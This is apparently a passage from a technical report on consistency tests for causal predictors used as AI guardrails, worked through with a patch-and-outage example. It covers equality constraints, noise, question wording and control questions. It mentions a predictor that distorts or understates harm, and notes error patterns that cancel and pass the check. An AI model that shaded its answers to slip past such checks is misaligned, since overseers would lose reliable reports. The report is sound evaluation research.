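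|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 37 | 7 | 16 | 14 |
| 4 | 175 | 15 | 90 | 70 |
| 5 | 781 | 31 | 440 | 310 |

Sixteen of the 30 equalities require only dates. The other 14 concern what happens after an intervention, which is what a guardrail has to forecast.

Missing arrows add further constraints. The version with leaks has four variables and lacks the arrows from strain to leak and from patch to outage, so its mechanisms have 9 free numbers instead of 15. This imposes six extra equalities, all among the observational answers. For example, among patched systems, leaks must be equally common with or without strain.

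Some of the equalities can be written without any observational answers. Kang and Tian point out that, without hidden causes, every interventional probability is a product of probabilities from regimes that leave just one variable alone. For the original three variables:

P(Z=1, H=1 | do(A=1)) = P(Z=1 | do(A=1, H=1)) × P(H=1 | do(Z=1, A=1)) = 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20

The count is the number of independent ways a model's answers can fail the test. It doesn't measure whether the answers are true, since any seven observational numbers that form a proper set of probabilities, even false ones, can be extended to a full set of 37 that satisfies all 30 equalities.

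### What remains testable with hidden causes

A hidden cause does not always weaken the test. In the front-door graph, with patch, leak and outage recorded and strain hidden, every regime is identifiable. The 37 numbers still depend on 7, and all 30 equalities still hold. Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* that this graph places no restriction on the observational probabilities, so an examiner can find a conflict only by asking about interventions.

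Other graphs with hidden causes do restrict the observational answers. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a system's engineers get a reminder, W, to install the patch. The reminder raises the share of systems with the patch from 70% to 90% among strained systems and from 10% to 30% among calm ones. Strain is hidden and leaks are unrecorded. This reminder is called an instrument because it affects the outcome only through the action and shares no hidden cause with the outcome.

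An instrument implies the instrumental inequality, which Pearl found in 1995. One case of it is

P(A=1, H=1 | W=0) + P(A=1, H=0 | W=1) ≤ 1

Suppose a predictor says that without a reminder, 60% of systems have the patch and fail, and that with a reminder, 50% have the patch and don't fail. If an engineer patched everything, at least 60% of systems would fail and at least 50% would not, which is impossible because the two shares can't sum to more than 1. Either these observational answers are wrong or the reminder affects outages in some way other than through patching. Sachs and colleagues show that for three yes-or-no variables there are exactly four such inequalities, and that together with the ordinary probability rules they are all that the graph implies for observational answers. The inequalities are easy to satisfy, and in the report's main example the corresponding sum is only 0.545.

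The instrument is more useful for testing interventional answers. *Inequality Constraints in Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Kang and Tian, 2012) derives the inequality from the fact that P(a, h | w) cannot exceed P(h | do(a)) for any w. With a reminder, 20.25% of systems have the patch and fail, and 39.75% have the patch and don't fail. So P(H=1 | do(A=1)) must lie between 0.2025 and 0.6025, a narrower range than the graph-free bounds of 0.175 to 0.675. The answer of 0.20 is within the graph-free bounds but just below the new lower bound.

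Hidden causes can also leave equalities that look nothing like ordinary independence. The best known is the Verma constraint, after Thomas Verma, who described it with Pearl in 1990. Take the graph with the reminder, patch, leak and outage in a chain, and with strain as a hidden cause of the patch and the outage. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, derive the constraint for this graph. Write z for the hidden strain. The joint probability of the recorded variables is

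P(w, a, m, h) = P(w) P(m | a) Σ_z P(a | w, z) P(h | m, z) P(z)

Dividing both sides by P(w) P(m | a) gives

P(a | w) P(h | w, a, m) = Σ_z P(a | w, z) P(h | m, z) P(z)

Now add up over the two values of a. On the right, P(a | w, z) adds up to 1 and disappears, and the reminder disappears with it:

Σ_a P(a | w) P(h | w, a, m) = Σ_z P(h | m, z) P(z) = P(h | do(m))

The left side must therefore be the same with and without a reminder. For an outage on a system with a leak, the sum is 0.6 × 0.4775 + 0.4 × 0.27125 = 0.395 with a reminder and 0.4 × 0.51875 + 0.6 × 0.3125 = 0.395 without one. The examiner can check that the two sums equal each other and that both equal the predictor's direct answer about causing a leak. Tian and Pearl note that adding an arrow from the reminder straight to outages leaves all the ordinary independences unchanged but removes the Verma constraint, so the constraint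 can detect an effect that an independence test would miss.

Finding all such constraints is hard. In *Inequality Constraints*, Kang and Tian sort the variables into groups connected by hidden causes and list inequalities for each group. The work grows as 3^(2m), where m is the size of the largest group, and the list is incomplete. For equalities, their paper on polynomial constraints starts from equations that express every answer in terms of the model's unknown mechanisms, then eliminates the unknowns. This leaves polynomial equations among the answers, including some that the earlier methods missed. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

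Sachs and colleagues now have a method that finds all the constraints for graphs in which each group of variables shares a single hidden cause. For one graph from quantum physics, with six observed variables, it took about 19 minutes to find 53,792 inequalities that do not follow from the rules of probability alone. For graphs outside this class, it may find only some of the constraints.

### Checking an equation before using it

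An examiner who wants many test equations may collect them from sources such as textbooks, software, simplified versions of longer formulas, or formulas for a similar graph. Each equation needs checking, because an invalid one would make an honest predictor fail. Freni and colleagues show that checking a formula is a separate problem from finding one.

The ID algorithm returns one valid formula, which gives little information about whether other formulas are valid. For the leak graph with strain recorded, it returns the adjustment formula, although the front-door formula is equally valid. In a second graph, the patch still acts through leaks, but there is no confounder, and the recorded third variable is a common effect of patch and outage, like the repair ticket. Adjusting for that variable is a mistake. Freni and colleagues work through a numerical version in which setting the treatment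 to 1 should give an average outcome of 1, but the adjustment formula gives −1/3.

Searching for a proof also doesn't always show whether a formula is valid. A computer can work through the possible do-calculus derivations and will eventually find one for the formula if it exists. If the formula is invalid, the search may never stop, because a derivation can always be made longer by multiplying by a sum that equals 1 and then removing it. Freni and colleagues know of no cleverer procedure that always stops, and suspect that there may be none.

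They propose trying to refute the formula instead. Their falsifier draws random mechanisms that fit the graph, including its hidden causes. It computes the interventional probabilities directly by removing the arrows into the treatment, then compares them with the formula's results. One mismatch proves the formula invalid, but a match is weaker evidence because an invalid formula can be right by accident. For example, P(h | a) would be correct if engineers happened to ignore strain when choosing which systems to patch. However, if the arithmetic is exact, such accidents have probability zero within the family of models that the falsifier samples, which is linear Gaussian in their software.

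Rounding breaks this guarantee. In a chain of twenty arrows that each halve the effect, the total effect is less than one millionth. A falsifier that ignores differences smaller than one millionth would accept a formula that gives zero. Freni and colleagues therefore recommend drawing whole-number parameters and calculating exactly, which puts an upper limit on the chance of accepting a wrong formula. It is not known whether a formula that passes in the linear Gaussian family holds for every model with the same graph.

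The safest way to generate equations is to work forwards, applying one do-calculus rule at a time. Whether a rule applies depends only on whether some variables separate others in a finite graph, which a computer can always decide. All the pairs of questions in the front-door table are valid for this reason. An examiner can combine them freely, but should run any formula from elsewhere through the falsifier first. For yes-or-no variables, the examiner can draw random probability tables and use exact fractions, and a mismatch is just as decisive. The predictor's own answers can't serve as this test because, as Mao and Little warn, a formula that gives the right result for one set of probabilities may still be invalid for the graph.

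## Whose causal graph is used, and when does an honest predictor fail?

A formula can follow correctly from a wrong graph, and a predictor's observational answers cannot show which graph is right. This follows from the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. They sort questions into observational, interventional, and counterfactual layers. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. A higher layer "collapses" into a lower one if every model that matches the true model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The theorem states that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having such a collapse.

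There are no exceptions between the observational and interventional layers. In one of their examples, half of all patients take a treatment and half recover, with no correlation between the two. The treatment may do nothing, in which case the recovery rate would stay at 0.5 if everyone took it. But the same records could also arise if a quarter of patients would recover only with the treatment and none of them took it. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate to 0.75.

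Independence among the variables narrows the possible causal graphs but often leaves several. In both X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y, X and Y are independent given Z, yet setting X affects Y only in the first. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information separates observational from interventional knowledge. In one family of models with n variables, this gap grows in proportion to n², even with unlimited observational data.

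A causal residual is therefore defined only relative to a graph, so the examiner needs a source for that graph. An answer of 0.35 for installing the patch has a residual of 0.075 if strain leads engineers to patch, but zero if patching affects strain instead.

### Three places to get a graph

The examiner may already know the graph, for example from company rules that tell engineers to patch systems under strain. A failure then has three possible explanations: the predictor's answers contradict each other, the predictor uses a different graph, or the examiner is wrong about the graph. Stating the graph as an assumption in both questions rules out the last two explanations, since the answers should agree within the assumed world even if the assumption is false. But the test then checks hypothetical answers, while a guardrail would rely on the predictor's actual forecast.

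Some causal knowledge is close to certain. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Compatibility* that if a coin flip triggers an intervention, then for anyone who knows how the coin works, the probability of an outcome given heads is the interventional probability. An examiner can ask how likely an outage is if an engineer installs a patch, and how likely it is given that the engineer installed the patch only because a coin came up heads. The two answers must be equal whichever causal graph is used.

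Another option is to build a synthetic world. In *Amortized Interventional Forecasting for Multivariate CIR Processes*, Sauter, Kandhai and colleagues (2026) wanted to forecast how the cost of insuring some companies' debt responds when the cost for another company jumps. We can't directly observe which companies affect which in real markets, so the researchers simulated groups of three companies with random causal links and shocked one company at a time.

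The examiner knows the graph of an invented world for certain. If the predictor has the graph too, a failure must come from the predictor's miscalculation, misreading or distortion. Invented worlds are therefore good for measuring baseline inconsistency, but they are less suited to detecting distortion, because a predictor that favours some real outcome may have no reason to distort its answers about an invented one. Results may also not carry over to real questions. In Sauter and colleagues' simulations, half of a shock faded within 8.9 days in one version and 2.5 days in the other, compared with 21 days in real data, and they advise reading their results as an optimistic bound.

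The examiner can also ask the predictor for its own graph and check its other answers against that graph. A failure then shows that the predictor's answers are inconsistent with each other, whether or not the graph is correct. However, the stated graph is itself an answer, and it may not match whatever produces the other answers. It may also constrain those answers very little. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that puts variables in an arbitrary order, draws an arrow from each one to all the later ones, and adds a hidden common cause to every pair. Its graphs never conflict, because none of them makes any effect identifiable.

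Jahn and Janzing (2026) saw something similar in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* when they asked language models which of seven variables, such as literacy, income and life expectancy, affect which others. Only one of the resulting graphs passed their compatibility test. That graph linked every pair of variables, so it could have failed only by containing a loop. An examiner who uses the predictor's own graph should therefore report both how many equalities the graph implies and how many the predictor breaks.

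### Checking stated graphs against each other

Stated graphs can also contradict one another. Faller and colleagues developed a test for such contradictions in the output of causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data. They run the same algorithm on overlapping sets of variables and check whether the resulting graphs are compatible.

In the main example, the widely used PC algorithm analyses X and Y with one extra variable and infers that X causes Y, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). With a different extra variable, it infers that Y causes X, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y). These results can't both be right, because X and Y are correlated and P(y | x) therefore differs from P(y). The conflict comes from a coincidental independence that violates one of the algorithm's assumptions, so collecting more data would not remove it.

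Causal graphs can be compatible in two senses. They are interventionally compatible if a single larger model could produce all the interventional probabilities they imply. They are graphically compatible if each can be obtained from the same larger graph by hiding the variables it leaves out. Neither kind of compatibility implies the other.

An examiner can apply the same idea to a predictor by asking about a few variables at a time. Suppose that, according to the predictor, strain leads engineers to install the patch and the patch causes outages. For its answers to be consistent, strain must also affect outages, unless two influences exactly cancel. If its answers also imply that strain affects outages other than through the patch, then it should answer a question about only the patch and outages by reporting that they share a common cause.

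Jahn and Janzing's published conditions require a common cause between the patch and outages whenever strain affects both, even if strain affects outages only through the patch. That chain is consistent, so some of the language models' rejected graphs may have been sound.

Statements about the strength of effects are harder to refute. Jahn and Janzing prove that in linear models, any list of pairwise effects that follows one causal order fits exactly one larger model, so they look at how much hidden confounding that model needs. Suppose three variables on a common scale all have correlations of 0.5. A predictor predicts that the first affects the second and third, and the second affects the third, each with a total strength of 0.5 and no confounding. Half of the first variable's effect on the third runs through the second, and the other 0.25 is direct. The first variable therefore adds 0.5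 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the correlation between the other two, which should be 0.625. To bring it back to 0.5, the model needs a hidden influence of exactly −0.125. Jahn and Janzing treat such a precise cancellation as evidence against the statements, but they don't treat its absence as evidence for them.

Incompatible graphs show that something is wrong, but not which graph is at fault. Faller and colleagues note that the graph over all the variables may even be correct. They still found many conflicts in 100 simulated datasets that met one algorithm's assumptions. Datasets with more conflicts tended to have more errors in the inferred graph (correlation 0.52, adjusted for the true graph's density). But when they used the number of conflicts to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked the worse one 28% of the time. They give no threshold for rejecting a set of graphs.

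### When an honest predictor is unsure of the graph

A predictor can also fail the test without making a mistake. Suppose half of a company's systems have a full log file (X), half have a crashed background process (Y), and 80% of those with a full log also have a crashed process, so P(x) = P(y) = 0.5 and P(y | x) = 0.8. A full log might crash the process, or a crashed process might fill the log with error messages. Sood and Shah use the same numbers in an example about being ill and seeing a doctor to show that observational data can fit both causal directions equally well.

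If the predictor considers the two graphs equally probable, its honest interventional answer is the average of the answers they imply:

P(y | do(x)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

| | P(y \| do(x)) | P(x \| do(y)) |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y → X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Honest average | 0.65 | 0.65 |

This averaging is standard Bayesian practice. Committing to a single graph can lead to overconfident answers, so Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues train a neural network on synthetic causal worlds to produce such averages directly (*Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, 2025). The Scientist AI predictor is similarly meant to weigh many causal models by how well they explain its data.

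Yet 0.65 fails the plain test under either graph, with a residual of −0.15 under X → Y and 0.15 under Y → X. The honest predictor also fails the check on two undated variables, which requires that at least one of the two interventions has no effect. Each graph meets this requirement with a different intervention, so in the average both seem to have an effect. The graph-free bounds are safer because every graph that fits the observational answers puts P(y | do(x)) between 0.4 and 0.9, and so does any average of their answers. The time-order check is also safe when the examiner knows the dates.

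To repair the test, the examiner asks about each graph separately:

1. Assuming that full logs cause crashes, what are the observational and interventional answers? What are they if crashes cause full logs? Each interventional answer must match the formula for its own graph.
2. How probable is each graph? The interventional answers, averaged with these probabilities, must match the direct answer of 0.65.
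3. How probable is each graph if someone fills the log? These probabilities must still be 0.5.

The last check is necessary because filling a log does not change how the system already worked. Without this check, a predictor could give 0.8 and 0.5 for the two graphs, then treat the intervention as evidence that crashes cause full logs, assign that graph a probability of 0.9, and return 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. Bengio and colleagues have a matching rule for the Scientist AI predictor's own released answers. They count causal models among the "past" variables, so setting a released answer must not change the models' probabilities.

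Seeing the result of an intervention, however, can change the probability of a causal claim. If someone fills the log and the process then crashes, the probability that full logs cause crashes should rise from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.65, or about 0.62.

The repaired test is weaker, because a tester can't disprove the graph probabilities using the company's records. By adjusting them, a predictor can justify any answer from 0.5 to 0.8. But it has to use the same graph probabilities for every question. If X → Y has probability p and Y → X has probability 1 − p, then P(y | do(x)) = 0.5 + 0.3p and P(x | do(y)) = 0.8 − 0.3p, so the two answers must add up to 1.3. A predictor that lowers the first to 0.56 therefore has to raise the second to 0.74, though it could avoid this by claiming that a hidden confounder is also possible.

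Asking about every graph soon becomes impossible as variables are added, because there are 25 loop-free graphs for three variables and 29,281 for five, even without hidden causes. The examiner can instead name the few graphs that matter and group the rest as "some other graph". Suppose the two graphs above have probability 0.45 each, the rest have 0.10 together, and all of them give the same observational answers. The named graphs contribute 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.585 to the average. Under the graph-free bounds, the answer for the remaining graphs is between 0.4 and 0.9, so they contribute between 0.04 and 0.09, and the direct answer must be between 0.625 and 0.675.

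### When the graph is certain but the mechanisms are not

A predictor may know which variables affect which without knowing how strongly, and this is often harmless. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if X causes Y with no confounding, P(y | do(x)) still equals P(y | x) after averaging over the possible mechanisms. It also derives a truncated factorisation for larger graphs. Both results assume that beliefs about separate mechanisms are independent, so learning how X arises would reveal nothing about how Y responds to it.

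The adjustment formula for the patch holds under the same condition, but it can fail if beliefs about how engineers choose systems to patch are linked to beliefs about outage rates. Suppose the whole company runs one of two versions of an operating system, and the predictor considers them equally probable. Half of the systems are under strain either way. Calm systems are also the same in both versions: 20% have the patch, and their outage rate with it is 0.15. Strained systems differ:

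| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strained systems with the patch | 90% | 30% |
| Outage rate of strained systems with the patch | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If an engineer installs the patch on a strained system, the installation gives no evidence about the version, so an honest predictor's outage probability is the plain average, 0.40. Across all systems, P(H=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.275.

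However, when a strained system is found with the patch, version 1 is three times as probable as version 2, so the observational answer for such a system is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50. The adjustment formula then gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.325, and the causal residual is −0.05.

The predictor is honest and knows the graph, but it seems to understate the harm of installing the patch. The formula holds exactly within either version, but the unknown version acts as a hidden confounder in the predictor's beliefs, even though every system in the company has the same one. The repair is again to ask for answers that assume each version in turn, then average them.

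Links of this kind can arise from missing data, even if the predictor's beliefs about separate mechanisms start out independent. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) explains that such beliefs remain independent as new records arrive if every record is complete. But if a record shows that a patched system failed and not whether it was under strain, the failure is mainly evidence about whichever kind of system engineers patch more often, strained or calm. The predictor's conclusions about outage rates should then depend on its beliefs about which systems engineers tend to patch.

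Incomplete records also make the exact calculation impractical. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) notes that the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of incomplete records, so a predictor has to approximate. Both problems matter for the Scientist AI predictor, because much of its data shows only what people said, not whether it was true.

When a predictor is uncertain about mechanisms, its answers also depend on the context of each question. Suppose it thinks the failure rate after patching is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, for an average of 0.30. If the examiner mentions that another patched system failed, the higher rate becomes five times as probable as the lower one, and the honest answer rises to about 0.43. Guo and colleagues show that interventional answers can shift in this way too. An examiner who mentions the other system in only one of two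 questions will therefore make an honest predictor's answers disagree.

### Loops, vague variables and actions with several versions

Some causal relationships are circular. For example, when strain slows a system down, users resend their requests, which adds to the strain. An honest predictor will predict that causing strain makes slow responses more likely and that causing slow responses makes strain more likely. No loop-free graph allows both effects. The hierarchy theorem also assumes that the mechanisms have an order in time.

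As before, the usual solution to a loop is to treat values at different times, such as strain at 9:00 and strain at 9:10, as separate variables. Sauter and colleagues similarly unroll the loops in their simulated markets into a fixed number of loop-free layers. If the intervals are too long, the loop returns, as when a question asks whether a system was slow and under strain "on Monday". The extra variables also require more questions.

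A vague variable can make correct answers disagree when it refers to different conditions in the observational and interventional questions. "Under strain" might mean that a system is short of memory or that its processor is overloaded. Suppose that half of the strained systems with the patch are short of memory and have an outage rate of 0.70, while the other half have overloaded processors and an outage rate of 0.10. The observational answer is then 0.40. If an engineer strains a patched system with a load test that affects only the processor, the correct interventional answer is 0.10. The graph implies that the two answers should be equal, but "strain" covers both conditions in the observational question and only processor overload in the interventional one.

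Testing a broad variable only on observational data will not reveal whether the model's interventional answers about it are wrong. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to models that combine detailed variables into broader ones. Matching the detailed world on every observational answer almost never guarantees that such a model also matches it on the interventional ones.

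Sometimes two variables are the same quantity under different names. Bengio and colleagues give the example of mass in kilograms and mass in pounds, where their framework can't distinguish between the two possible directions of the causal arrow. Nobody can change one without changing the other, so the examiner should treat them as a single variable.

An action can also be ambiguous. An engineer might install the patch while the system is running or restart the system first. Suppose restarting removes any strain. Installing the patch everywhere without restarting gives an outage probability of 0.275, but restarting first gives 0.15, the rate for calm systems with the patch. A predictor that considers the two methods equally probable should answer 0.2125. This looks like an understatement of harm next to the usual 0.275, but the predictor has only averaged over the two methods.

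*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in experiments on language models and lists three remedies from the causal inference literature. The examiner can specify the action more precisely, check whether the answer stays the same across several versions, or find conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful. For the patch, the simplest remedy is to name the method. If a guardrail has to judge a proposal that doesn't name one, the examiner can ask about each method and average the answers, weighting each by the predictor's probability for that method.

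Some actions influence a variable without fixing its value. In Sauter and colleagues' simulations, a shock scales up the mechanism that sets a company's insurance cost by about 20%, but the cost still responds to its usual causes. Likewise, if a manager encourages engineers to install the patch more often, the engineers may still favour strained systems, in which case the patch is still evidence of strain. The formulas for do(x) don't apply, because the arrows into the variable are still there. So the question should make clear that someone installs the patch regardless of the system's state.

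The wording of a question creates a similar ambiguity. Yang and colleagues found that changing a patient's gender in medical questions changed the language model DeepSeek-R1's answers 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing its meaning changed them 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone was not evidence of sensitivity to gender. Replacing "the system has the patch" with "an engineer installs the patch" changes the wording as well as the meaning, so some of the residual may come from the wording alone.

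## How are the questions asked and the disagreement measured?

An examiner can run the test on the patch example in five steps:

1. Choose a target, here P(H=1 | do(A=1)), and a graph, here the one in which strain affects both patching and outages.
2. List the observational answers that the formula needs. The adjustment formula needs three: the probability of strain, and the outage rates of calm and strained systems that have the patch.
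3. Ask each observational question in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with the same background description but none of the other questions or answers.
4. Ask the interventional question directly, also in a fresh context.
5. Put the observational answers into the formula and subtract the result from the direct answer to get the causal residual.

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of strain of 0.52, outage rates of 0.17 without strain and 0.38 with it, and a direct answer of 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.17 + 0.52 × 0.38 = 0.279, so the residual is 0.24 − 0.279, or about −0.039.

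Fresh contexts matter because a model with its earlier answers in context can calculate the number that fits them. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, used separate conversations for a related check. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.5 for a chain of events that left an imaginary American homeless, then asked how probable each link was. The model's diagram included a link from losing an apartment to losing contact with family, but in a separate conversation the model gave that link a probability of only 0.05.

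Their prompts also described one event in two ways, as being fired from three jobs in two years in one question and as being unable to keep a job in the next. An examiner should describe each event in the same words every time.

The answers should also take the same form. A model can state a probability, or the examiner can read off the probability it assigns to the word "yes". *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that these are different measurements, so mixing them could create a residual. One stated probability seems to be enough for capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many responses. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it was a much poorer summary in weak models.

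### Which systems can fail the test

Some programs store one explicit causal model, run it to get observational answers, and replace a mechanism in it to get interventional ones. Such a program always passes if the examiner uses the program's own graph, because the two kinds of answer then agree by construction. They would still agree if someone tampered with the model. For example, lowering the outage rate of strained, patched systems from 0.40 to 0.25 would lower both the direct answer and the formula's result to 0.20.

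A neural network that answers each question separately is not guaranteed to give interventional answers that agree with observational ones. *Do-PFN* (2025) and Sauter and colleagues' market forecaster are networks of this kind. In training, a simulator samples a causal model and gives the network observational data and a question about an intervention. The simulated result of the intervention is the correct answer. After training, the network computes each answer from the data and the question in a single pass, with no constraint that makes it agree with a separate set of observational answers.

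Other world models predict the next state from the current state and an action. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that their predictions have the form of interventional answers because the action is a separate input. But it grants that a model trained only on passive observations may learn spurious correlations. If the company trained such a model on records that don't include strain, the model could return 0.35 for installing the patch.

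The Scientist AI predictor could also fail the test, because Bengio and colleagues expect that its probabilities will never be exactly consistent. It can answer quickly, in one pass through a network, or more slowly, by averaging over explanations proposed by a component called the Explainer. An examiner should use the same method for interventional and observational questions. Each answer depends only on the current question, so the examiner doesn't need to start a fresh context each time.

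Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to be trained to answer interventional questions, for example with statements generated from small causal graphs. But their formal training target covers only questions without a "do", and they leave extending it to future work. A predictor could therefore match that target exactly and still have a residual.

### Wording the two questions

The question "How likely is an outage if a system has the patch installed?" is ambiguous because "if" can describe an observation or an intervention. The answer is 0.35 for a system that someone finds with the patch, and 0.275 for a system on which someone installs it.

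Mentioning an engineer doesn't fix this. If all we know is that an engineer installed the patch, 0.35 is still the right answer, because engineers mostly choose systems under strain. The question has to say that the choice had nothing to do with the system's condition. A suitable pair would be:

- **Observed:** "An inspector picks one of the company's systems at random, changes nothing, and finds that it has the patch. How likely is an outage in the next week?"
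- **Set from outside:** "An inspector picks one of the company's systems at random and, without checking its condition, makes sure that it has the patch. How likely is an outage in the next week?"

Both versions have the same random choice and time period. The phrase "makes sure" covers systems that already have the patch, which the intervention leaves unchanged.

The different wording can still affect the answers, and larger changes to a text tend to have larger effects. Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical prompts for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model's answer to one yes-or-no question flipped in 6% of cases when they changed 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words), and in 14% when they changed 60%. An examiner should therefore compare the residual with the effect of paraphrases that change about as much text as the switch from "finds" to "makes sure".

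*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) presents the same record of coin tosses in four wordings and uses the differences between the answers as a noise floor. Repeating a single wording would miss the variation from paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the variation from paraphrasing.

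### Control questions

Control questions can show whether the predictor treats the two wordings differently for the right reason. Suppose that each system has an indicator light inside its case that comes on exactly when the system is under strain. Nobody looks at the light, and nothing depends on it. The first control asks about the light, which has no effect on outages. The second asks about strain, which has an effect and no confounder. The correct outage probabilities are:

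| Condition | Someone finds it | Someone brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | 0.36 | 0.215 |
| The system is under strain | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When the light is found on, the system must be under strain, and 180 of the 500 strained systems have outages, so the probability of an outage is 36%. Switching the light on by hand gives no information about strain, so the probability is just the overall outage rate. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of an extreme version, in which a common cause fully determines two variables. Observing one variable then makes the other certain, but setting it leaves the other at its base rate.

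The two controls detect opposite mistakes. A predictor that treats every question as observational returns 0.36 all four times and fails the first control. One that falls back on the overall rate whenever someone intervenes returns 0.215 for both interventions and fails the second. If a predictor fails either control, its residual for the patch may only reflect a misinterpretation of the question.

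The second control is complicated because "strain" covers several conditions, and an intervention might produce an unusual mix of them. Haghighat and Janzing define an intervention on such a broad event as a random draw from its specific versions, in their natural proportions. This makes the observational and interventional answers equal when the cause is unconfounded. The examiner could say that the inspector picks one of the company's past cases of strain at random and reproduces it.

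### How noise affects the residual

Suppose each of the four answers in the patch test has independent random noise with standard deviation s. The effect of each error on the residual depends on the answer's role in the formula:

| Answer | Correct value | Change in the residual per unit of error | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct interventional answer | 0.275 | 1 | 1 × s² |
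| Outage rate, calm with patch | 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.25 × s² |
| Outage rate, strained with patch | 0.40 | −0.5 | 0.25 × s² |
| Probability of strain | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.0625 × s² |

The last multiplier is the difference between the two outage rates, 0.40 − 0.15. The variances add up to 1.5625s², so the residual has a standard deviation of 1.25s.

If s is 0.05, the residual's standard deviation is 0.0625. The residual of −0.039 from the first example is therefore well within the noise, and so is a single reading of −0.075, the gap for a predictor that answers 0.20 instead of 0.275. The standard error of an average over n repeats is the standard deviation divided by √n. For a gap of 0.075 to be at least three standard errors, n must be at least (3 × 0.0625 / 0.075)² = 6.25, so the examiner needs seven repeats of each question.

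Even then, the average would exceed the three-standard-error threshold only slightly more than half the time, because noise is about as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Detecting the gap 95% of the time takes 15 repeats.

The direct answer contributes most of the noise, so the direct question should be repeated most. Asking it ten times, each of the two outage-rate questions five times and the strain question three times takes 23 answers, and gives slightly better precision than asking all four questions seven times, which takes 28.

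Using more answers does not always make a formula noisier. The front-door formula for the patch uses six observational answers, but its residual has a standard deviation of only about 1.17s because it spreads the weight over more outage rates.

Running many checks raises the chance of a false alarm. The graph of strain, patch and outage implies 30 equalities. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a predictor that satisfies all of them still has about an 8% chance of showing a disagreement larger than three standard errors on at least one.

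Repeating a question does not remove systematic error. If a predictor rounds every answer to the nearest 0.05, its direct answer is always 0.25 or 0.30 instead of 0.275, and the residual stays at -0.025 or +0.025. An error caused by one wording also remains however often that wording is repeated, so it is better to use seven wordings once each than one wording seven times. The test cannot detect some systematic errors. If the predictor understates the direct answer and both outage rates by 0.05, the errors cancel and the residual is zero.

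A residual also does not show which answer is wrong. Suppose the predictor's direct answer is correct, but it wrongly puts the probability of strain at 0.2. The formula then gives 0.20, and the residual is 0.075. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model with the wrong observational probabilities is not guaranteed to give valid interventional answers, even if its causal knowledge is correct. The examiner should therefore also check the observational answers against any existing records.

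### Rare conditions

Observational answers are least reliable for conditions that rarely occur, and the adjustment formula can give those answers a lot of weight. Suppose engineers had patched only 4 of the 500 calm systems, but still 400 of the strained ones. Calm systems would then make up about 1% of patched systems, so the outage rate among patched calm systems would barely affect the observational answer for patched systems as a whole. The adjustment formula would still give that rate a weight of 0.5, because half of all systems are calm.

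If the true rate is 0.15, an estimate from four systems has a standard error of about 0.18. Half of that, 0.09, is more than the 0.075 gap the examiner is looking for. The predictor may have other evidence, such as knowledge of similar patches, but the company's records can hardly show whether its answer is right.

Calculating a conditional probability from two other answers can magnify their errors. If 1% of systems have a patch and 0.4% have both the patch and an outage, the outage rate among patched systems is 40%. An error of 0.2 percentage points in the second figure changes that rate by 20 percentage points. The examiner can avoid dividing by a small and uncertain number by asking for the rate directly.

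Rare outcomes should be compared in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because a small difference between two probabilities can be a large proportional one. In Haghighat and Janzing's example, the calculation puts the probability of long-term homelessness at 0.05%, while one of the model's answers mentions a figure of about 0.2%. The difference is only 0.0015, but the second figure is about four times the first. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail also uses log-odds. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, so an examiner of such a guardrail should calculate the residual in log-odds as well.

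An examiner can reduce false alarms by leaving out questions about conditions below some minimum probability. But this can exclude actions that people have rarely or never tried, which a guardrail may have to judge.

### Test worlds with known answers

The examiner can find out how often the procedure itself goes wrong by running it on test worlds where every required equality is known to hold. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates such worlds. The program draws a random causal graph, gives each variable a random mechanism, and produces data, causal questions and their answers. To calculate the effect of a treatment, it simulates both settings with the same random values for the background variables and subtracts one average outcome from the other.

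They tested the program by checking whether its worlds obey the three do-calculus rules. They generated two worlds for each of 24 combinations of settings, with four to six variables per world and no hidden ones. The check had four steps:

1. For each rule, find the groups of variables to which the rule applies according to the graph.
2. Simulate the interventions on both sides of the rule's equation, with 50,000 samples each.
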